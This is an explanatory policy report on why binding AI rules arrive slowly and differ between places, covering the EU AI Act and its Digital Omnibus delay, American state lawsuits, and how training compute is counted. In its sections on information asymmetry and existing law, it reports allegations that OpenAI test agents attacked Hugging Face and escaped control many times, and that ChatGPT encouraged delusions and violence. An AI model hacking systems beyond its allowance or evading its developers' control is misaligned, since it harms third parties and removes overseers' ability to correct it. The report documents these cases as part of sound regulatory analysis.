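# Why Binding AI Regulation Has Been Slow and Fragmented, and What Governing Compute Could Add

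## What are binding AI rules, and what is compute?

A binding AI rule places a duty on those who build, sell or use artificial intelligence, and a court or regulator can penalize anyone who breaks it. Governments have discussed such rules for years, but much of what they have agreed on together is principles and pledges that nobody can enforce. At the end of 2026, the European Union has a general AI law, the United States has state laws but no general federal one, and China has a series of narrower measures, most written by government departments.

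Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone who has those can copy them, whereas chips are physical objects that a handful of companies make. For this reason, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes compute as the most governable of the three inputs. Compute governance means using control over compute, or information about it, to set and enforce rules on AI.

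### Kinds of legal instrument

"AI regulation" can refer to at least six kinds of instrument, which differ in who can enforce them and who can undo them.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (a law that a legislature passes) | Courts, and any regulator that the statute empowers | The legislature; in many countries also a court, on constitutional grounds |
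| Agency regulation (a rule that a government body writes under powers from a statute) | The agency, through fines or licences, and the courts | The agency itself, the legislature or a court |
| Executive order (a president's instruction to the government) | The president, over officials; over companies only through powers that a statute already grants | The same president or the next one; a court |
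| Treaty (an agreement between states) | Other states, by whatever procedure the treaty sets up; against companies, usually only through national law | Any state that withdraws, for its own part |
| Technical standard (a detailed specification from a standards body) | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | The standards body |
| Voluntary commitment (a public promise by a company) | Nobody directly | The company |

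The EU's AI Act is formally a "regulation", but this report treats it as a statute because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, passed it together. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose changes to it but cannot make them alone. China regulates AI more through government departments. Xiaotong Sun's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, from the University of Turku, lists interim measures on generative AI that seven departments wrote jointly, and rules on labelling AI-made content that four departments issued in 2025. AI entered China's national statutes only with an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026.

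American practice shows how much the power to undo matters. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made developers report on their largest training runs. It could reach companies because the Defense Production Act, a statute from 1950, already let the president demand information from industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the duty went with it. The AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers for the export of AI chips, was an agency regulation. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025 and rescinded it in May, without a vote in Congress on either occasion. An order of December 2025 shows the limits of the form from another side. In it President Trump told the Commerce Secretary to identify "onerous" state AI laws and the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them. The state laws stayed in force, since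 it takes a court or Congress to displace them. (Lawyers call the displacement of state law by federal law preemption.)

Standards and promises matter more than the table suggests when a statute relies on them. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards for the AI Act in ten areas. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but those that do are presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties, so delays in the standards also cause problems for the law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is similar in that signing is optional but the underlying duties are binding. The Commission published the code in July 2025, after nearly 1,000 people took part in the drafting. No such statute backs the Frontier AI Safety Commitments as a whole, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A company that abandoned them would face criticism and perhaps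 no other consequence.

A president or an agency can act in weeks or months, but a successor can reverse the action about as fast. A statute generally takes longer to pass but is harder to repeal.

### What "slow" and "fragmented" mean

Slowness here means the time from the formal proposal of a rule to the day a court or regulator can penalise someone for breaking it. The date of the legislature's vote is a poor substitute because duties often begin later, and penalties later still. For example, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them, including with fines, began only on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. This measure does not show whether the time was well spent, and some of it clearly goes to consultation that improves the law.

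Rules are fragmented when the same AI system meets different duties, definitions or regulators depending on where its developer works or sells. For example, OpenAI began to release its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, pointed out that the American government's review of the model before release was voluntary and did not amount to clearance, while Europe has no check before release. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply once such a model is on the market there. A California law, SB 53, puts duties to reduce risk on large AI developers. A company that offered a comparable system in China would have to label the system's output.

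Even the class of systems in question varies. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of "frontier AI" and lists several. The Seoul commitments define it as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, while statutes tend to use a fixed amount of training compute. The two definitions can cover the same models when a statute is drafted but different ones later, because the most advanced models change while the statute's threshold stays the same until somebody amends it.

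Slowness and fragmentation are separate issues, and neither is necessarily a fault. The EU's AI Act took five years, but it gave 27 countries a single law. The 50 American states could each pass a law within a single legislative session, which would be faster but would leave developers with 50 different laws to follow.

### Training, inference and the machines that do them

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, with a fixed procedure for combining them with text to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, computers run passages through the model, compare each prediction with the token that follows, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for trillions of tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a family of models, divides the process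 into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns the structure of language and a great deal about the world by predicting text. In post-training, developers tune it to follow instructions and improve particular skills such as coding, in Meta's case through several rounds of human feedback.

Inference means running the finished model. The parameters no longer change, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. One answer takes very little compute compared with training, but a popular service produces billions of them. Since 2024 developers have also sold "reasoning" models, which generate a lot of intermediate text before they answer and so increase the share of compute used for inference.

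Both activities consist mainly of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. An AI chip is a processor designed for this arithmetic, and it performs many thousands of calculations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games, and Nvidia sells the best-known ones. AI Safety Fundamentals, which produces teaching material on the subject, cites a Georgetown University estimate that the same work can cost tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips. A data centre is a building that houses the chips and the power supply, cooling and network cables that let them work as one machine.

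Analysts often state the size of these facilities in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. Some companies that train models rent most of their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, give or take half a million. OpenAI rents nearly all of this compute from cloud providers such as Microsoft and Oracle, and Anthropic also rents most of its hardware.

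The same estimates show that the final training run can be a small part of a developer's total compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and R&D. Epoch AI has broken down the R&D portion only for 2024, when most of it went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

### Counting training compute

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. It measures an amount of work. (The similar-looking FLOPS, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip.) For language models there is a simple rule of thumb:

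training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the 6 as the sum of the arithmetic in two steps of training. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. It then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP.

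The largest of Meta's models in that family, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 38 followed by 24 zeros, which matches the figure Meta gives for pre-training. The model therefore falls between the two best-known legal thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in the revoked US executive order.

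The rule is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier. That puts Llama between 3.2 and 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is all above the EU's threshold, but a model closer to a threshold could fall on either side. Counting the wrong parameters can cause a larger error. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. *UberWeb* (2026) lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Using the active parameters gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 4 × 10^25, about thirty times too much, and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

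Another way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run, and the share of that speed the chips achieved. If 30,000 H100s run for 45 days, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second, the total at 40% of top speed is about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The 40% is the weak point, because outsiders have to guess it and it varies a good deal. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a much smaller model, records that the chips ran at well under 10% of their top speed during post-training. Its developers added up every phase and arrived at 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about 175 times below the EU's threshold for extra duties on the largest models, so they concluded that those duties did not apply to them.

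Running a model, known as inference, takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the 6 used in training, because it needs only the prediction step. Inference has therefore used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 47 trillion tokens, or 47,000 tokens (roughly 35,000 words) for each of a billion users.

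### The largest training runs in 2026

GPT-6 Astra has the highest published estimate of training compute, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate comes from Our World in Data, a research publication that draws on Epoch AI's database, and is some 25 times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI had earlier listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

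Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. GPT-6 Astra used less than twice the training compute of Grok 4, which came out fourteen months earlier, in July 2025. Growth may have slowed, but there is too little public data to tell. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models. The seven largest known training runs are all from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's models rank with the best, but none is among the seven, quite possibly because outsiders don't have enough information to estimate their compute.

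Existing estimates of training compute are imprecise. Epoch AI grades them by confidence, and according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a "confident" figure may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. A larger training run also doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch AI has argued that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the whole project probably used more once the earlier experiments are counted.

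### Two questions

Why have binding AI rules been so slow to arrive, and why do they differ so much between places? If lawmaking stays slow and fragmented, how far could controls on chips and data centres substitute for new laws, or make existing ones easier to enforce?

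## Why does law-making run slower than AI development?

Legislatures lagged behind new technology long before AI, and legal scholars call this the pacing problem. A bill goes through drafting, consultation, committees and votes, and these steps take roughly as long for a fast-moving technology as for a slow one. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under no meaningful rules at all, as law professor Gary Marchant described in his 2011 chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who try to keep up face a choice between "reckless action", meaning regulation without enough facts, and "paralysis". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legislatures also amend old laws and courts reinterpret them, but often only after something has gone wrong.

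The growth of training compute, about fivefold a year, gives a rough measure of the gap. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for that rate runs from fourfold to sixfold. Suppose a law takes 40 months, which is about how long the EU's AI Act took from proposal to entry into force. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows over that period by g^(40/12):

| Growth per year | Growth over 40 months |
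|---|---|
| 4× | about 100× |
| 5× | about 210× |
| 6× | about 390× |

If drafters set a threshold at the size of the largest current training run, the largest run would be 100 to 200 times that size when the law took effect, and many unremarkable models would also exceed the threshold. The gap would be wider still by the time a regulator could impose penalties. That took 64 months for general-purpose models in the EU, long enough for the largest run to grow by a factor of about 1,600 to 5,300 if it grew fourfold to fivefold a year.

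Training compute may not keep growing at this rate. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers may reach that limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and nothing makes up for it, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and growth over 40 months would fall from 210-fold to about 70-fold. Growth from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra was slower still. At that pace, compute would grow only about sixfold in 40 months, though this figure rests on two uncertain estimates.

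A hundredfold increase in compute doesn't make a model a hundred times more capable, and it hardly matters for many laws. A ban on deceiving customers, for example, applies to large and small models alike. Growth in compute matters most for laws that name a number or describe a particular design, which new methods can also make outdated. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't use reasoning.

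### Collingridge's dilemma

A faster legislature would still have to know what to prohibit. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, this happens because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct later attempts at control.

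Chatbots fit this description fairly well. In 2021 few legislators would have thought to regulate software that encourages a user's paranoia, or an AI agent that breaks into another company's network during a test. By October 2026 American states were suing over both. By then ChatGPT had nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the states' complaints, so any strict rule would disrupt many users and businesses.

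Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, and he favoured controls that can adapt as evidence comes in. For AI, that might mean a statute with a fixed review date, or one that lets an agency update the technical details. But rules that are easy to correct are also easy to abandon, as the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule showed.

### What developers know and regulators don't

Collingridge was concerned with facts that nobody has yet. Some of the relevant facts about AI already exist, but only the developers have them, which economists call information asymmetry.

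In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that they had "recently become aware" of the incident. The Iowa office announced that the group wanted OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show it could control them. The request carried no penalty for refusal.

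California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, as ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. By OpenAI's account, the company found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are right, the regulator lacked information that OpenAI had, and OpenAI itself didn't know what its agents were doing. A duty to report incidents would address only the first problem, since a company can't report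 what it hasn't noticed.

This slows legislation because a legislature that wants to regulate such tests needs to know how often they go wrong and what it would cost to contain them. Developers have most of that information and a stake in the answer. A legislature can require them to disclose it, but that takes a separate law, so the information may come too late for the original bill.

### Definitions, standards and staff

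Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated "high-impact systems" but left the definition of that term to later regulations. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites the bill as an example of how the lack of a consistent description of AI slows legislation. Legal scholars criticized the missing definition, and the bill stalled. It lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so the definition was not the only reason it never passed.

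Drafters face a trade-off between precision and durability. A precise definition helps companies understand how the law applies to them, but it goes out of date. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that legislators don't have to rewrite broad principles for each new invention if those principles don't mention a technology. However, such principles leave more for regulators and courts to decide, and even broad wording can become outdated. Congress tried to make the US Copyright Act of 1976 neutral between technologies, but home video recorders and later digital streaming led to disputes that Congress had not foreseen.

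A law with a good definition may still be hard to apply. If a statute requires a model to be "secure", somebody has to specify the test, the conditions and the pass mark before an inspector can check it. Standards bodies usually settle these details by consensus among companies and experts, which is slow when the experts still disagree about how to measure the property. This is one reason a law can take effect late even if the legislature passes it on schedule.

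Inspections also need qualified staff, and developers often want to hire the people best qualified to examine a frontier model, at salaries few governments can match. *Both eyes open* (2023) models one proposed remedy, "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the targets and private firms compete to check that developers meet them. The government would still need enough expertise to tell good private regulators from bad ones.

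### The fear of regulating first

A government may have the facts, definitions and staff it needs to regulate AI and still hold back, because it expects regulation to send investment elsewhere or let a rival get ahead. A simple game between two countries, A and B, illustrates this. In each cell, the first number is A's result and the second is B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B regulates | B waits |
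|---|---|---|
| **A regulates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A waits** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B regulates, A does better by waiting (4 instead of 3), because it attracts the companies that want to avoid B's rules. If B waits, A still does better by waiting (2 instead of 1), because otherwise it loses companies to B. B is in the same position, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both wait and get 2 each although they would get 3 each if both regulated.

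These numbers are assumptions, and small changes to them can change the result. Suppose A's market is so large that companies will follow its rules to keep selling there. Regulating alone might then be worth 2.5 to A instead of 1, and A would regulate even if B waited. Or suppose AI accidents in one country also harm the other, so the country that waits alone gets only 2.5 instead of 4. Each country would then prefer to regulate if it expected the other to, and credible assurances could be enough to get both to regulate.

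The race argument depends on how much investment a country loses by regulating, and on how much governments believe it would lose. A government that expects companies to leave may delay regulation even if none would have left. Companies have a reason to encourage that belief, and they lobby heavily in Washington, so forceful speeches about the race are poor evidence that the argument is true.

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) applies similar reasoning to developers. A company that has to take costly precautions would like its rivals to take them too. There is some evidence of this in Meta's conduct. In August 2026 it agreed to stronger child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement with American states, and soon afterwards it urged its competitors to adopt similar ones, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*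 (2026). This makes common rules look more achievable than the table suggests, provided that somebody can impose them on all the companies at once, but nobody can do so internationally. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, observes that those with power over AI hold different kinds of it and may have little incentive to use it for a common end.

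### The case for waiting

Some of the delay may be useful, because a rule written too early can target the wrong thing. *Architecture Without an Architect?* notes that some early attempts to regulate cyber activities over-reached. *Both eyes open* finds a similar danger in its model of AI companies, where stricter oversight tends to slow development that would have done little harm if the risks are low and a company gains a lot of speed by neglecting safety. Whether AI meets those conditions is uncertain and disputed.

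The argument can be made more exact. Let p be the chance that an early rule has the wrong target, C the cost of living with it or replacing it, and H the harm that a well-aimed rule would prevent during the wait. Waiting is better if

p × C > (1 − p) × H

If a legislature thinks it is as likely to be wrong as right, it should wait only if a bad rule would do more damage than a good rule would prevent. If it thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being right, it should wait if the damage from a bad rule would be more than a quarter of the harm a good rule would prevent. If that harm is very large or irreversible, even a small chance of preventing it can justify acting early.

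This reasoning assumes that the legislature will know more later and will still be able to act. Collingridge's dilemma casts doubt on the second assumption. The first holds only if somebody is collecting the information, so it is odd to use the case for waiting against a law that only requires developers to report what they find. Such a law can also target the wrong thing, but C is small because the law forbids very little.

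Some people also defend differences between jurisdictions. In 1932 US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis argued that a single state could serve as a laboratory, trying out policies without risk to the rest of the country. This works reasonably well for rules on how schools or employers use AI, because the effects stay mostly local and other states can compare the results. It works less well for frontier models, because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If it follows the strictest state's rules across the country, states can't compare the effects of different rules. The risks also cross state lines, since an agent being tested in California can attack a computer anywhere.

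### Existing law and the suits against OpenAI

AI companies have always been subject to laws that don't depend on a definition of AI. In most countries, people can sue over negligence and defective products, and regulators can penalize businesses that mislead consumers.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly claim that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

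The states' cases against OpenAI rest on different legal grounds. Arizona's relies entirely on consumer protection law, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. It covers false statements about safety, hidden features that make users dependent, inadequate age checks and testing, unlicensed medical and legal advice, and the failure to secure the environments in which OpenAI tests its agents. Arkansas adds negligence, public nuisance (harm to the community at large) and defective design, while Montana adds its privacy law. The states want civil penalties, the deletion of data, and court orders that could halt some advanced testing until OpenAI has specific safeguards in place.

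These suits show that existing law can be applied quickly to new technology. California filed its complaint about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, while a new statute would probably still have been in committee. Resolving a suit can take much longer, though. In October 2023, many states sued Meta over its effects on children, and the settlement came almost three years later.

Such suits also do little before harm occurs. Consumer protection and negligence law do not require a developer to obtain a licence, pass a test or tell anyone about a dangerous result before it releases a model. An attorney general can issue subpoenas, but usually needs some reason to suspect a violation first. The threat of damages gives companies a reason to be careful, but that incentive is weakest for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Idaho refers in its complaint to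 "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", which no award of damages could make up for.

Deception claims are also weak because they depend on what the company has said. A developer that promised less about safety would be less exposed to them, even if its products were just as dangerous. Claims of unfairness or defective design don't depend on the company's statements, but they require a court to decide how safe an AI system should be, and judges have few technical standards for deciding that.

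Florida is trying to use existing law before further harm occurs. It sued OpenAI on 1 June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) announced the case as the first of its kind by any state. On 28 September, Florida asked the court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state argued that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had themselves "asked the government to tie them to the mast". A judge who granted the request would in effect be writing safety rules for frontier models, but the rules would rest on evidence gathered for one case and bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could carry on as before.

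Case-by-case enforcement can also add to fragmentation. Florida's case and the eight from October put many of the same claims before nine state courts, which may reach different conclusions. California has since sued too, as has Texas (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). A settlement could impose one set of terms across several states, but only on the company that signs it.

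### Evidence to look for in each country

The possible causes of delay leave different traces in a country's record.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing problem | Other technical laws take about as long; legislators rewrite the AI bill to cover systems that appeared after they began | The legislature passes other complex laws in months while the AI bill sits untouched |
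| Collingridge's dilemma | Opponents first object that nobody has shown any harm, and later that too much depends on the technology | Legislators had evidence of harm and a cheap remedy early on but did nothing |
| Information asymmetry | Officials learn of incidents from victims or the press; bills move faster after a disclosure | Officials had detailed reports from developers and still did not act |
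| Difficulty of definition | Drafts keep changing which systems they cover, or leave the question to later regulations | Legislators agreed early on what the law would cover, and the delay came from something else |
| Missing standards and staff | The law passes but its start date slips; the regulator has unfilled posts | The standards are ready and the regulator has its staff, but the date slips anyway |
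| Fear of regulating first | The government weakens its rules when a rival does, and tightens them when a rival does | The government keeps strict rules whatever its rivals do |

The timing of a delay is better evidence of its cause than ministers' explanations are. A government that has given in to industry may blame missing standards, and one that never wanted a law may cite competition with China. If missing standards are the real cause, the delay should end soon after the standards are ready.

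## Why did the European Union pass an AI law and then delay parts of it?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 as a product safety law. The EU already regulated toys, lifts and medical devices this way. A manufacturer makes sure its product meets the legal requirements, puts a CE mark on it, and can then sell it in every member state. The Commission extended this method to AI and sorted AI systems by risk. It proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. "High-risk" systems would be legal if their developers met certain requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes would need only a notice telling people that AI was involved, and most other AI would face no new duties.

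A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection, such as a lift (Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws). Or it may serve one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III, which include sorting job applications, grading exams and deciding who gets welfare benefits.

This scheme depends on knowing what a system is for, and a large language model has no single purpose. The same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. Some member states saw the problem before ChatGPT made it obvious. The Council agreed on its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and the text already covered "general purpose" AI but left most of the details for the Commission to decide later. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and voted to impose duties on the developers of the underlying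 models.

### The dispute of late 2023

The final negotiations nearly broke down over these models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that the models' developers should follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and that the law should regulate only the applications built on them. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and both companies warned that strict rules would make it harder to compete with larger American rivals. The Parliament's negotiators objected that a small company building an application can't repair a flaw in another company's model, so the duties would fall on the wrong companies.

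The two sides reached a deal in December 2023. Under it, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, written with the developers' help, would supply the details. The three governments got the code they wanted, but it is backed by binding duties and fines.

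The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans were to apply first, then the duties for general-purpose models, and the high-risk requirements last, because they needed the most preparation.

### How a high-risk duty becomes usable

Consider software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires it to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and several other bodies have to act before a developer can test for that:

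1. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a technical specification.
2. Committees of experts, many of them from companies, agree on a text, and the national standards bodies vote on it.
3. The Commission checks the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. It then becomes a "harmonised standard", which carries the legal presumption of compliance.
4. The developer assesses its own system, writes the documentation and adds the CE mark. For some systems, such as many medical devices, an independent inspection company has to do the assessment.
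5. A national authority checks systems on the market and can fine the developer or order a withdrawal.

A developer that skips the standard has to convince the authority that its own tests are good enough, which is expensive and uncertain, especially for a small company.

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. The first harmonised standard, on how AI companies manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. If the high-risk requirements had started on the original date of 2 August 2026, companies would have had no harmonised standard to follow.

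The Commission also missed the Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the guidelines as still in draft when the EU postponed the requirements in July. Companies with borderline systems could not be sure whether they had to comply.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact, according to a parliamentary briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The authorities are also needed before some systems can reach the market, because each country has to approve the inspection companies that assess them.

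### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, to amend the Act. Under the proposal, the high-risk requirements would have begun 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 for the Annex III uses and August 2028 for products. The Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and made those deadlines the fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty about the dates, but the requirements can't start sooner if the standards are ready early.

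Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but according to the law portal Mondaq, disagreement over regulated products delayed it. The European Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk requirements would have applied.

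The new dates are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
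| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A supervised test scheme, or "sandbox", in every country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The time from the proposal to the first possible penalty will be 80 months for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, 88 months for high-risk products, and 64 months for general-purpose models.

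The postponement also lets more high-risk systems avoid the requirements. A system that is on the market before the requirements begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the Omnibus clarifies that selling a single unit exempts every later unit of the same model. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements. Under the original dates, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Only systems meant for public authorities face a final deadline, in August 2030.

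Several other changes narrow the Act permanently:

- AI that only improves comfort, efficiency or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- Machinery leaves the main high-risk regime. The Commission has to write comparable requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028.
- For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission can switch off individual requirements where existing product law protects people equally well.
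- Employers no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. They only have to take measures to support such learning.
- Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

Other parts of the Omnibus make the Act stricter. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaks these bans if it built the system for that purpose, or if it could have foreseen such output and did not take reasonable precautions. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, also becomes the sole supervisor of most applications that companies build on their own models, and of AI inside the largest online platforms. It can inspect these companies' premises in the EU and impose daily penalties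 of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

### The arguments over the delay

In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union says it postponed the requirements because standards and national authorities were not ready on time, and argues that keeping the old date would have raised costs more than it was worth. It also says that the changes do not lower the level of protection. That is hard to reconcile with the hiring tool above, which would have been subject to the requirements under the old dates.

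Companies had asked for a broader delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause covering general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were putting European companies at a disadvantage. The Commission refused at the time. Two months later Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank whose report on competitiveness had shaped EU policy, called for pausing only the high-risk rules.

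Some critics of the Act thought that the Omnibus did too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) regards the changes as mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo thinks the requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that postponing them does not fix this.

More than 120 civil society groups, including trade unions, objected from the other direction. They warned in November 2025 that the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, which included the AI amendments, would be the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. This criticism is weaker against the delay than against the permanent exemptions, because the standards were missing and a delay is enough to solve that problem. Taking machinery out of the main regime needs a different justification, and the official one is that manufacturers would otherwise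 have to satisfy two overlapping laws.

### Why the rules for general-purpose models kept their dates

The duties for general-purpose models and the Commission's power to enforce them both began on the dates in the original Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change the enforcement date. The code of practice was late, however. It was due by 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

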